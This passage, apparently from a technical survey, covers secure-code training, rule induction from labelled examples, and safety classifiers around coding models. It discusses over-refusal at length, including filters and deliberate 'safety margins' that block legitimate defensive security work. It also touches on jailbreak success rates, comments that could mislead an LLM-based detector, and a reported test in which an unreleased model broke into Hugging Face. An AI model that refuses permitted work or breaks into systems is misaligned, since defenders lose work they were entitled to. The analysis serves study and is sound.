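PurpCode's rewards rank a refusal above a vulnerable program, and SecCoderX's reverse that order. Each order suits its system, because PurpCode also has to learn when to refuse, whereas SecCoderX deals only with programming tasks that have a secure solution. Using SecCoderX's reward on requests for malware would push a model towards complying.

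Comparing a program with the original reply is only a rough substitute for testing it. If the original program did not work, the reward is higher for a secure program with much the same structure, which may not work either. When Wu and colleagues left out the similarity term, the functionality score fell by 5.6 percentage points, so the term helps preserve working code. But security rose by 2.0 points, and their combined measure of secure, working code improved slightly. Without the vulnerability grader, security fell by 6.0 points, almost to the level before training. They measured security with the benchmarks' own checks, so the measured improvement does not depend on the judgments of the grader used in training.

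## Deriving rules from examples

A developer may have thousands of labelled requests or graded replies but no written policy that explains them. Rule induction turns these examples into rules that a person can read and edit. The developer can then see what the annotators have been rewarding, use the rules to label more examples, or give the rules to a grader.

### Three meanings of "rule learning"

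Researchers use the phrase "rule learning" for at least three tasks. PurpCode's rule-learning stage teaches a model to apply rules that people have already written. *SecureLion* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues), from the same Amazon contest, uses the phrase for rule induction, in which a model infers new rules from code samples. Other systems start with a fixed set of rules and learn which to apply to each case or, as in Rule-Based Rewards, how much weight to give each one.

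A developer who teaches a model existing rules knows what the model should have learned and can test for it. A rule derived from examples may itself be wrong, so the developer has to test the rule before testing any model trained on it.

### Six requests and two rules

Suppose a developer has these six labelled requests and wants a rule that explains them.

| | Request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write an exploit to get into a competitor's server | Refuse |
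| 2 | Write a keylogger I can hide on a colleague's laptop | Refuse |
| 3 | Write a program that scrambles a company's files and demands payment | Refuse |
| 4 | Explain how keyloggers work | Answer |
| 5 | Write a script that checks whether my server runs an outdated version of React | Answer |
| 6 | Write a program that encrypts my backups | Answer |

A language model might propose the rule "refuse any request that names an attack tool". The rule gets four labels right, but it wrongly allows request 3, which describes ransomware without naming it, and wrongly refuses request 4, in which the user only asks for an explanation.

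Given those two errors, the model might revise the rule to "refuse requests for code that breaks into a computer, spies on its user or holds its files to ransom". This rule matches all six labels, but so does "refuse requests for code to use on someone else's computer without permission". If a user asks for an exploit to test their own server, the model should refuse under the first rule and may help under the second. PurpCode's policy and Anthropic's usage policy also differ on this case, and the six examples don't determine which answer is correct.

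### Compressing preferences into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) automates this search. Constitutional AI uses written principles to choose between replies, while the inverse method starts with the choices and searches for a short list of principles, or constitution, that would lead a model to make them again. Its data consists of pairs of replies, each marked to show which one an annotator preferred. A developer could put labelled requests in this form by pairing a refusal of each request with an answer to it.

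The aim is to find the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c.

Here p is the set of original choices, and p_M(c) is the set of choices a language model M makes with c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

A language model looks at one pair of replies at a time and proposes principles that might explain the choice between them, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these are near-duplicates, so a program groups them by meaning and keeps one at random from each group. The model then tests each remaining principle on every pair, recording whether it favours the first reply, favours the second or does not apply. A principle's score is the number of correct choices minus the number of incorrect ones, so 40 correct and 15 incorrect gives 25. The program keeps the highest-scoring principles, usually five.

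By default, the program also discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs. This makes sense for broad preferences such as politeness, but it would be a serious problem in secure coding, where a rule about `yaml.load` might always be correct but apply to only one request in a hundred. The developer would have to lower the threshold or derive rules separately for each type of weakness.

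Findeis and colleagues tested whether the method could recover known rules by building 30 pairs from three arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 37.8% of the choices by default and 86.7% when given a derived constitution. They then derived constitutions from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and tested them on 65 others. They also ran this test with every label reversed.

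| AlpacaEval labels | GPT-4o's agreement by default | With a derived constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

GPT-4o already shared most of the original preferences, so a constitution added little. The constitutions improved its results on the reversed labels by a large margin, but reversing GPT-4o's default choices gave 72.3%, so they did no better than an instruction to choose the reply that seems worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39.5% on the reversed labels with the same constitutions, so a derived rule may work with one model and fail with another.

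Testing the principles mattered more than any other step. A principle can seem to explain one choice but be a poor guide to the others. When the researchers picked principles at random from the groups instead of testing them, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels fell from 66.4% to 40.8%.

Findeis and colleagues also tried the method on safety data. They derived one set of constitutions from 100 pairs labelled for harmlessness and another from 100 labelled for helpfulness, then used each set to label 1,000 new pairs. Each set beat the default model on its own type of data but did poorly on the other. The harmlessness constitutions all included principles against promoting illegal actions. A developer who derived a coding policy only from examples of harm could therefore expect rules that give too little weight to helpfulness.

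### Extracting rules from a model's reasoning

In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) turn derived rules into a reward for training. They show the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a pair of replies, tell it which one won, and ask why a user might have preferred it. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts rules from its own chain of thought and merges the duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of the original statements. This produced 25 rules from 256 pairs of chatbot replies. One rule is "Prioritize security measures, error handling, and technical robustness in solutions."

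During reinforcement learning, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, decides whether each reply satisfies each rule. If a reply satisfies m of K rules, it earns

10 × m/K − 7.5,

which Wang and Xiong add to the score from an ordinary reward model. With 25 rules, each one is worth 0.4 points. A reply that breaks the security rule can therefore make up the loss by satisfying a rule about tone or clear sections. This may be acceptable for general chat, but a developer training a model to write secure code would need to give the security rule more weight or make it a condition for any reward.

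Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B with these rewards and compared it with models trained with the same reward model but without the rules. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and a correction removes the advantage of longer replies. The model trained with the rules won 21.6% of these comparisons, and the best model trained without them won 16.8%.

The extracted rules do not account for all of this gain. Wang and Xiong also wrote their own requirement that the grader accept only concise replies. Without it, the corrected win rate fell to 16.5%, slightly below the best comparison model. The uncorrected rate was still higher, at 21.6% against 16.8%, so the extracted rules alone seem to have improved the results mainly by encouraging longer replies.

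The grader also did not always apply the rules consistently, despite their clear wording. Wang and Xiong ran it 100 times on each of 20 replies, with some randomness in its output. On average, it gave its more common answer 83.6% of the time. The researchers removed the randomness during training, which makes the grader consistent but not necessarily correct. A rule such as "prioritize security measures" still leaves the grader to decide which measures a program needs.

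### Choosing which rules to apply

Another problem with a long list of rules is that most of them won't apply to a given request. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, the Rule Adapter, to choose five rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of replies. GPT-4 wrote the pool, so the method selects existing rules rather than deriving new ones from examples.

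To create training data for the Rule Adapter, a larger model scored both replies in each pair from 0 to 1 on all 100 rules. If the replies score aᵢ and bᵢ on rule i, the priority of that rule is

|aᵢ − bᵢ| + γ × sim(x, uᵢ).

The second term measures how similar the request x is in meaning to the text of the rule uᵢ, and γ sets its weight. If one reply contains a phishing email and the other declines to write it, a rule against fraud gets a high priority because the replies differ on it and it fits the request. A rule about medical advice gets a low priority. The Rule Adapter was trained on 63,000 pairs to predict the top five rules without scoring all 100.

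Li and colleagues then used the Rule Adapter to label 1,000 new pairs of replies. They marked the reply with the higher average score on the five chosen rules as preferred, and trained a reward model on the results. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the correct reply. Its last two columns cover questions from the Do Not Answer test, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests that contain alarming words.

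| Labelling method | All safety tests | Do Not Answer | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting reward model) | 92.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4, without rules | 93.4 | 79.4 | 96.0 |
| Five random rules | 93.3 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| Five rules from the Rule Adapter | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

The Rule Adapter gave the best overall score, but it made the reward model worse at recognising that a harmless request should be answered. Compared with the starting model, the new one judged about 19 more of the 136 Do Not Answer pairs correctly and about 8 fewer of the 250 harmless ones. Accuracy on harmless requests also fell when Li and colleagues relabelled human preference data. With 5,000 pairs, it was 89.6% for the Rule Adapter's labels and 94.0% for the human labels. This is probably because the pool consists of safety rules, which give few reasons to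 prefer a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal.

Selecting rules could also suit secure coding. PurpCode must analyse flawed code before it can choose its coding hints, but a trained selector could choose rules without that analysis. Li and colleagues tested their selector only on general safety, so their results don't show how well it would choose among software weaknesses.

### Rules in the form of programs

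BlueCodeAgent, a 2025 system, summarises red-team examples, which are attempts to make a model misbehave, into principles for judging coding requests and code. Columbia University's LionCoder team, which built SecureLion, instead had a language model write rules as Python functions. The team needed to find the flaws that the CodeGuru analyser would flag, but could see only its reports, not its rules.

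For each type of vulnerability, Peng and colleagues gave a language model pairs of vulnerable and fixed snippets along with CodeGuru's reports. The model wrote a function that takes any Python program and returns the suspicious lines. The researchers measured how often each function missed flaws or raised false alarms on code the model had not seen, then read some of the failures to decide whether the function needed more work. They ended up with 139 detectors for around 150 types of vulnerability, without writing any of the logic by hand.

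A detector for the YAML flaw, for example, might search for the text `yaml.load`. It would wrongly flag a comment that mentions the function and miss a program that imports `load` under another name. A better version would parse the program's structure, ignore comments and trace the import. A developer can read either version and see why it flags a line. An attacker also cannot suppress either version's warnings with a persuasive comment or variable name, which might work on a language model.

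SecureLion passes the lines its detectors flag as hints to another model, which repairs vulnerable code. Flagged code isn't blocked, so a false alarm does less damage than it would in a filter. The repair model reduced vulnerable code by 75.9% but cut the share of programming problems solved from 52.5% to 48.6%. Peng and colleagues do not report the detectors' error rates or test the repair model without the hints, so the detectors' contribution to either figure is unknown.

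Peng and colleagues also tested hand-written rules in the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B. A rule against `yaml.load` reduced its use from 24 replies to 10, while a rule that named a safe replacement reduced it to 3. But as they added replacement rules for other functions, the model's score on one coding test fell by as much as 13.4 percentage points, because it had begun inserting safe code that the task did not need. A rule derived from examples should therefore include the fix as well as the flaw, and the developer should remove rules that add little.

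### When several rules fit

The technique and permission rules for the six requests are a small example of a general problem. Findeis and colleagues ran their method six times on the original AlpacaEval preferences, using different random samples. Three of the six constitutions included principles favouring wordy or redundant replies, but one included a principle favouring concise replies.

Two rules can both match the labels closely and still conflict. If each matches 90% of the labels and they make their mistakes on different cases, they disagree on 20% of cases. Choosing the rule with the slightly higher score could decide an important policy question by accident.

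A developer can look for these conflicts by repeating the induction on different samples and applying all the resulting rules to new requests. Experts then need to label only the requests on which the rules disagree. In the six-request example, one such request would be the exploit for the user's own server. Its label would show which rule to keep, or that the policy needs an explicit decision about permission.

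### When a rule fits but is not the reason

Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can predict an annotator's choices without being the annotator's reason for them. An annotator who prefers thorough replies will often choose longer ones, so the principle "prefer longer replies" may predict those choices well. A developer who uses that principle to label new replies will reward padding as much as useful detail.

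Wang and Xiong's method is open to the same error because DeepSeek-R1 is told which reply won before it explains why. In one published example, about the role of zoos in conservation, it criticises the losing reply for opening with "Did you know". The annotator may have cared about this, or it may just be a difference that DeepSeek-R1 could point to. Wang and Xiong found that rules from the chain of thought led to better training results than rules from the final explanation (corrected win rates of 21.6% and 19.7%), but this doesn't show that those rules match the annotator's reasons.

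The same doubt applies when a developer derives rules from a trained model's refusals to find out what policy it has learned. The developer can test a rule by changing only the feature it names. If the model follows the permission rule, changing "a competitor's server" to "my own server" should turn a refusal into an answer. The developer should also keep the server's owner the same and replace alarming words such as "exploit" with plain descriptions. If the model's responses change with the wording but not with the owner, the permission rule describes its behaviour poorly, even if it matched every original label.

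### When the labels are wrong

An induced rule can also turn labelling errors into policy. If an annotator had mistakenly labelled request 4, the question about how keyloggers work, as a request to refuse, the rule "refuse anything about break-ins, spying or extortion" would match all six labels. That rule would stop the model from answering ordinary questions about security, even though it looks reasonable.

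Contest rules can have a similar effect. Sahai and colleagues counted any Python code given in response to a malicious request as a failure, so Peng and colleagues removed code blocks from all their training replies to such requests. A developer who derived rules from those replies alone would not know about the scoring convention and might conclude that a refusal must never include code, even a harmless defensive script.

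Static analysers introduce errors of their own. Peng and colleagues found that CodeGuru flags a line that opens an image without closing it, but only if the snippet also imports the image library. A detector that learned to check for the import would match CodeGuru's labels, even though the import doesn't affect whether the program closes the file.

How the researchers submitted files made an even larger difference. CodeGuru reported 2,120 vulnerabilities when they compressed 48,441 Python files one by one, but 668 when they put the same files into a single archive. Anyone deriving rules from the second scan would have treated as safe many patterns that the first scan flagged.

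As with graders, testing a rule on more labels from the same source will not expose these errors. The developer needs independent labels, for example from a different analyser, from experts who have not seen the rule, or from running the program to check whether it leaves the file open. Searching the data for near-identical code with opposite labels is an easier check and would have found the image example.

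## Filters and classifiers around the model, and the security work they block

A developer who finds a bad rule in a trained model has to retrain the model to remove it. Many developers therefore enforce part of their policy with filters, which are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. A filter can block a message, pass it to a weaker model or make the model try again. Filters also stop legitimate work, and during 2026 several security professionals complained publicly that safeguards kept them from defending their own systems.

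### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter searches for patterns that a programmer has written, such as the names of unsafe functions. It runs almost instantly, and the programmer can change a rule by editing a line. Patterns work well on content that always looks much the same, like a call to `yaml.load`, but poorly on requests, which people can word in many ways.

A classifier trained on examples can recognise a request by its meaning. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, are based on a written policy, or constitution, which lists kinds of content to block and similar kinds to allow. A language model writes many requests and replies of each kind, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. The reply classifier works while the main model is still writing, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. In Anthropic's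 automated tests, which mainly concerned chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, starts with a check on the main model's internal activity that takes little compute. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

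Such low rates are harder to reach in cybersecurity because programmers deal with passwords, encryption and security flaws every day. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a classifier for chemical weapons can block everything related to the subject without affecting many users.

A filter can also read the policy each time it runs, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. This model reasons about whether a message breaks the policy before giving a verdict, so the developer can read the reasoning behind a surprising one. But the model has to interpret any vague wording in the policy. Given PurpCode's ban on code that "could enable" malicious activity, it would have to decide how much the ban covers. In its own services, OpenAI limits the delay and cost of this reasoning by using small, fast classifiers to select the messages that need it.

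| Filter | What changing a rule takes | Speed | Main source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded patterns | Editing the code | Almost instant | The same text can be harmful or harmless |
| Classifier trained on generated examples | Editing the policy, generating new examples, retraining and testing | Fast | Gaps and wrong labels in the examples |
| Classifier that reads the policy | Editing the policy and testing | Slowest | Vague wording, or a misreading of clear wording |

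Retraining a classifier can take months. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used a very broad biology classifier. Anthropic later explained that the alternative was to hold the model back until research on the safeguards had progressed. Each adjustment had to avoid both false alarms and missed threats, and the result had to withstand jailbreaks. The improved classifier arrived on 6 August, two months after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it cut biology blocks by about 85%. Most of the requests blocked before then were therefore ones that Anthropic later chose to allow.

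### AlquistCoder's three routes

In AlquistCoder, Kobza and colleagues put one filter in front of the coding model and another behind it. The first is a classifier that reads the user's messages and labels the latest request as benign, sensitive or malicious. The label determines which instructions the coding model receives. A benign request gets a full answer, a sensitive one gets a short answer without detailed explanation, and a malicious one gets a polite refusal. Kobza and colleagues reason that short answers are harder to misuse, but they are also less useful to a defender who needs the details.

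The contest limited a team's additional models to 800 million parameters in total, so the classifier had to be small. Kobza and colleagues chose ModernBERT Large, a model that reads text but does not write it, partly because its original training data included a lot of code. They trained it on about 220,000 examples that contained only users' messages. In some examples, each message looked innocent but the conversation as a whole had a malicious goal.

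The second filter checks replies for vulnerable code. The contest rules barred static analysers from the live systems, so the team trained another ModernBERT classifier on code that CodeGuru had already checked, and added hand-written rules. If the filter flags a reply, the coding model revises it up to twice. The user then receives the last version without a further check.

On code from the contest, this filter wrongly flagged 10% of secure samples and missed 34% of vulnerable ones. Its overall accuracy was 88%, so it was wrong on 12% of samples. If p is the share of samples that were vulnerable, then

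0.34p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.12,

which gives a p of about 8%. Out of 1,000 samples, the filter would catch about 55 of the 83 vulnerable ones and wrongly flag about 92 of the 917 secure ones. Nearly two in three alarms would therefore be false, even though the filter is right about 90% of secure code. That is tolerable when an alarm only triggers a rewrite. It would be a serious fault in a filter that blocked the reply.

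Kobza and colleagues also tested the coding model with and without its filters on three parts of CyberSecEval.

| Measure | Model alone | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code when given instructions | 92.59% | 94.01% |
| Secure code when completing a program | 89.17% | 89.46% |
| Legitimate cybersecurity requests refused | 3.87% | 12.0% |

The filters made the code slightly more secure and tripled the refusals. These tests understate the first filter's benefits because they leave out the malicious requests it is meant to catch. But they reveal a problem that the team's other tests missed. On three sets of legitimate requests from Amazon, the input classifier let through between 98.5% and 100%. Those sets contain ordinary programming tasks and questions about general security concepts, whereas the CyberSecEval requests resemble attacks. A filter that raises almost no false alarms on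 ordinary requests can still block legitimate work by security professionals.

### Which cyber requests Anthropic blocks

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is available only to users Anthropic approved. On Fable 5, classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, which Anthropic published with examples.

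| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
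| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

These categories settle some cases that PurpCode's lists leave open. The administrator's script for reporting failed logins is log analysis, so it is clearly benign. An exploit for the React flaw is high-risk even when the user owns the server, because the classifiers cannot verify ownership. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly carry out some of the prohibited activities, including evading antivirus software in a test, but it blocks these activities because they appear so often in real attacks and can do so much harm.

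The rule on finding vulnerabilities is harder to apply. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not flaws that only top experts would normally discover. Telling them apart requires knowing how hard a flaw is to find and what rival models can do, and neither is clear from a request to check some code. The distinction also changes whenever another company releases a better model. Fable 5.1, released in September, has a simpler rule that allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

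Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models have narrower safeguards. The company's July 2026 support page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, lists only two blocked categories, prohibited use and high-risk dual use. Verified users can apply to have the block on high-risk dual use lifted.

### Blocking safe requests on purpose

Some false alarms on Fable are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

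Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score, and the developer blocks every request that scores above a threshold. Among 1,000 security requests, ten are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier might stop nine of the ten and block 50 legitimate requests. With a lower one, it might stop all ten and block 300. Lowering the threshold therefore stops one more harmful request and blocks 250 more legitimate ones. That may be reasonable if the harmful request could lead to an attack on a hospital, but the 250 users who are blocked don't benefit.

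Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. A classifier it added before restoring access on 1 July also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber abilities. The system card still reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the classifiers trigger more often than on Opus 5.

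There is some evidence that these safeguards prevent misuse. In an internal test that The Hacker News (2026) describes, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks, though the test did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner also sent the model harmful single-message requests using 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none.

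By default, Anthropic's apps switch to Claude Opus 4.8 to answer a flagged cyber request instead of refusing it, and they notify the user. The conversation then stays on Opus. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that switching back may trigger the classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question about a project could trigger a block if the project contains a malware sample.

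The notice at least lets users report mistakes. Anthropic first made its Fable 5 safeguards on AI development invisible, so users could not tell when one had affected an answer. It reversed this within days and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic explained in the statement that invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives, whereas visible ones have to withstand people probing them.

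### What "under 5% of sessions" means

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News points out that this figure counts every fallback, including those that correctly stopped a harmful request. The figure is therefore not a false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the classifiers block.

The average also covers all users, most of whom never ask about security. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be 3%. A model with a reported rate of "under 5%" could therefore be unusable for a security analyst.

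Anthropic's support pages suggest that its classifiers often flag security work. Anthropic says in its article on model switching that Fable 5 and 5.1 can help with routine cybersecurity tasks but that users should expect "high fallback rates". Its billing rules also suggest this. Customers pay for requests that the biology, AI-development and model-copying classifiers block before any output appears, but not for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity. Anthropic's reason is that false positives were lowest in the three paid categories as of September 2026.

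An independent test can measure refusals of harmful and legitimate requests separately. *Toward a safer future*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduced one such test, the Safety Index. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The index draws on four public tests, including a version of CyberSecEval, and one of the company's own that checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

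Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, so their scores include the effect of any filters that the service applies. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety classifiers. This setup reflects what a determined attacker would face, but differences in scores do not come from training alone. A closed model could outscore an open one because of a filter that another company could leave out when hosting the model. Artificial Analysis therefore also checks whether a refusal came from the service or from the model.

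The index is less informative about defensive work because Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out areas where the right answer depends heavily on context. A penetration tester's request for an exploit is one such case. A service could therefore score well by refusing to write ransomware and answering plainly harmless questions, even if it blocked most of the tester's work.

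### Defenders' accounts of blocked work

The most direct evidence about blocked defensive work comes from individual accounts. They establish that particular kinds of failure happen, but not how often.

Some of the accounts describe work that Anthropic's own categories treat as benign. Soon after Fable 5's launch, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that the model had passed his routine tasks to Opus 4.8, including incident response, detection and basic forensics (establishing what happened on a machine). If other users saw the same pattern, the classifiers would seem to be reacting to cybersecurity as a topic much more than to whether a request was malicious. Lee was describing initial testing of the first version, and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers.

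In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer techtipsy describes being stopped by Claude Code's safeguards during a one-line fix. Fixing a simple flaw is benign under Anthropic's categories, so this block looks like a classifier error or part of the safety margin. techtipsy also complains that when a popular exploit appears that might affect their product, Claude refuses to help check whether attackers could adapt the published code to work against it. Adapting an exploit is high-risk dual use, so Anthropic intended the safeguard to block this request. A better classifier would solve the first problem, but the second would require a different policy or proof that the developer owns the product.

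In both cases the developer had an alternative. techtipsy used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. That outcome also supports the blogger's main argument that criminals can use open-weight models too, without needing approval.

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when safeguards block legitimate work. When a model refuses a task, the analyst has to do it by hand, and the delay matters most during an attack. Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, which refused the forensic request. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which delayed its response. This is a second-hand account, and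 Bianco does not name the model that refused or say whether a filter was responsible.

Bianco argues that the penalty used to be worth accepting because the leading closed models were so much better than the alternatives. Now open-weight models have mostly caught up in reasoning, while the newest closed models have tighter safeguards. The argument is stronger for routine work, where an open model is good enough, than for finding subtle flaws in large programs. Anthropic restricts its models for that task because it considers them better than anything else an attacker can get.

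Controlled studies support part of the complaint. The strictest models that Saebo and colleagues tested also refused many safe requests about software flaws. Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning predicts refusal better than claims of authorisation do, which fits Lee's impression that the topic matters more than the purpose. But they studied models from 2024, so their results don't show how the 2026 classifiers behave.

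Security teams could collect better figures. Bianco recommends that they monitor how often models refuse their requests and have a fallback model ready. If they also recorded each task and whether the service or the model refused it, they could tell which kinds of legitimate work the filters disrupt most.

### Verified access and its critics

The laboratories mainly respond to the problem of blocked security work by loosening the safeguards for people who can prove who they are. A verification programme checks their identity before the conversation starts, so a classifier does not have to infer it from the request.

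Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
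| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The requirements increase with the risk. An individual applying for Defense Access needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, must also provide evidence such as professional certifications and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Organisations at this level must run background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

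OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, under which GPT-5.5 will write the React exploit for a vetted defender, follows the same principle.

One objection is that these programmes give private companies too much power over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that a security team's advantage once came from its talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Anthropic's published criteria give some support to this concern. According to an October version of its support page, Anthropic considers an organisation's legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest defender could therefore be refused access for reasons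 that have little to do with its own conduct.

Small teams also face obstacles. Individuals cannot get Red Team Access, so an independent researcher who develops exploits for a living would have to join or form an organisation. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on client work, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. A company that discovers during an attack that it needs access cannot wait even two days for a decision.

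The programme also raises a privacy concern, because it requires Anthropic to retain data to look for misuse. The blog techtipsy objects to giving up both identity documents and control over confidential code, as most applicants must. But an organisation already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

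Some legitimate work remains blocked even after approval. For example, the programme prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier, although the usage policy can be read as allowing a company to test its own server with one. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may interrupt approved users while it works to reduce false positives.

Anthropic has tried other ways to reach defenders. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, announced that the model would power Claude Security, a product for Enterprise customers, and later the defensive tools of the company's partners. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. A dedicated product can offer a model's ability to find and fix flaws without giving every customer unrestricted use of the model. That helps large companies more than it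 helps someone like techtipsy, who was working in Claude Code.

Techtipsy should not have needed special access for the one-line repair either. Anthropic says that users do not have to join the programme for everyday secure development, including fixing known flaws. Users who apply because a classifier has mistaken such work for an attack are submitting identity documents to get around a fault in the filter. Before it opened its strongest models to the public, Anthropic had acknowledged that making safeguards precise as well as strong was "a major challenge". It said this while expanding Project Glasswing, its earlier programme for selected defenders, and also said that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release.

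## Explicit rules and learning from examples compared

Filters catch some of a model's mistakes, but the developer still has to decide how to train the model. Liu and colleagues compared their written rules with earlier methods, in which a model infers the rules from examples of secure and insecure code. They used one base model, and other researchers have since retested some of the results.

### The tests

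Most of the comparisons use the tests below, with the graders that Liu and colleagues chose.

| Test | Requests | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval secure coding | Programming tasks in several languages | Code in which CodeGuru finds no flaw |
| CodeLMSec | Tasks likely to produce flawed code | Code in which CodeQL finds no flaw |
| CWEval (Python part) | Tasks with a security risk | Code that is secure and also works |
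| CyberSecEval MITRE | 1,000 requests for help with attack techniques | No malicious help |
| CyberSecEval false refusal | 750 harmless requests that resemble attacks | An appropriate answer |
| XSCode | 589 short requests for ordinary features in risky-sounding language | Secure code, without a refusal |

CWEval is the hardest of the coding tests to pass by accident, because a refusal or an empty program fails it, but its Python part is small. All the published Python scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks, so a 4-point gap would be a difference of one task.

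### SafeCoder and ProSec

SafeCoder learns from pairs of programs. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for code changes that fixed a security flaw and kept the versions from before and after each fix. GPT-4 then wrote a request that both versions would satisfy. One request is for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure version makes a 2,048-bit key and the insecure one makes a 1,024-bit key, which is too short, but the example doesn't include a rule about minimum length.

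A program marks the tokens that differ between the two versions, and the security training uses only those. If the model gives probability p to a marked token in the secure version, the loss is −log p. If it gives probability q to a marked token in the insecure version, the loss is −log(1 − q). Suppose each key length is one token, and the model gives 0.2 to "2048" and 0.7 to "1024". The losses are 1.61 and 1.20. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the losses fall to 0.22 and 0.11.

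He et al. mixed these pairs with ordinary training examples to preserve the models' other abilities. Across six models, the share of secure code rose from about 60% to about 90%, with little loss in those abilities.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) objected in *PROSEC* that real fixes are too scarce. SafeCoder's search had produced only 465 examples from 145 million code changes. Their method, ProSec, starts from CWE definitions. A language model writes programming tasks in which a given weakness is likely to appear, and the model being trained attempts them. When a static analyser finds a flaw, the same model repairs its code using the analyser's report. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce the repaired version.

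Xu and colleagues also had to stop the model from applying fixes where they aren't needed. A model that learns to clean text before putting it on a web page may start cleaning text it only prints to a command line. They therefore added pairs in which the task is ordinary and the normal code is the preferred reply. ProSec uses written rules to decide what the model trains on, but the model learns from pairs of programs, as in SafeCoder.

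### Four recipes on one base model

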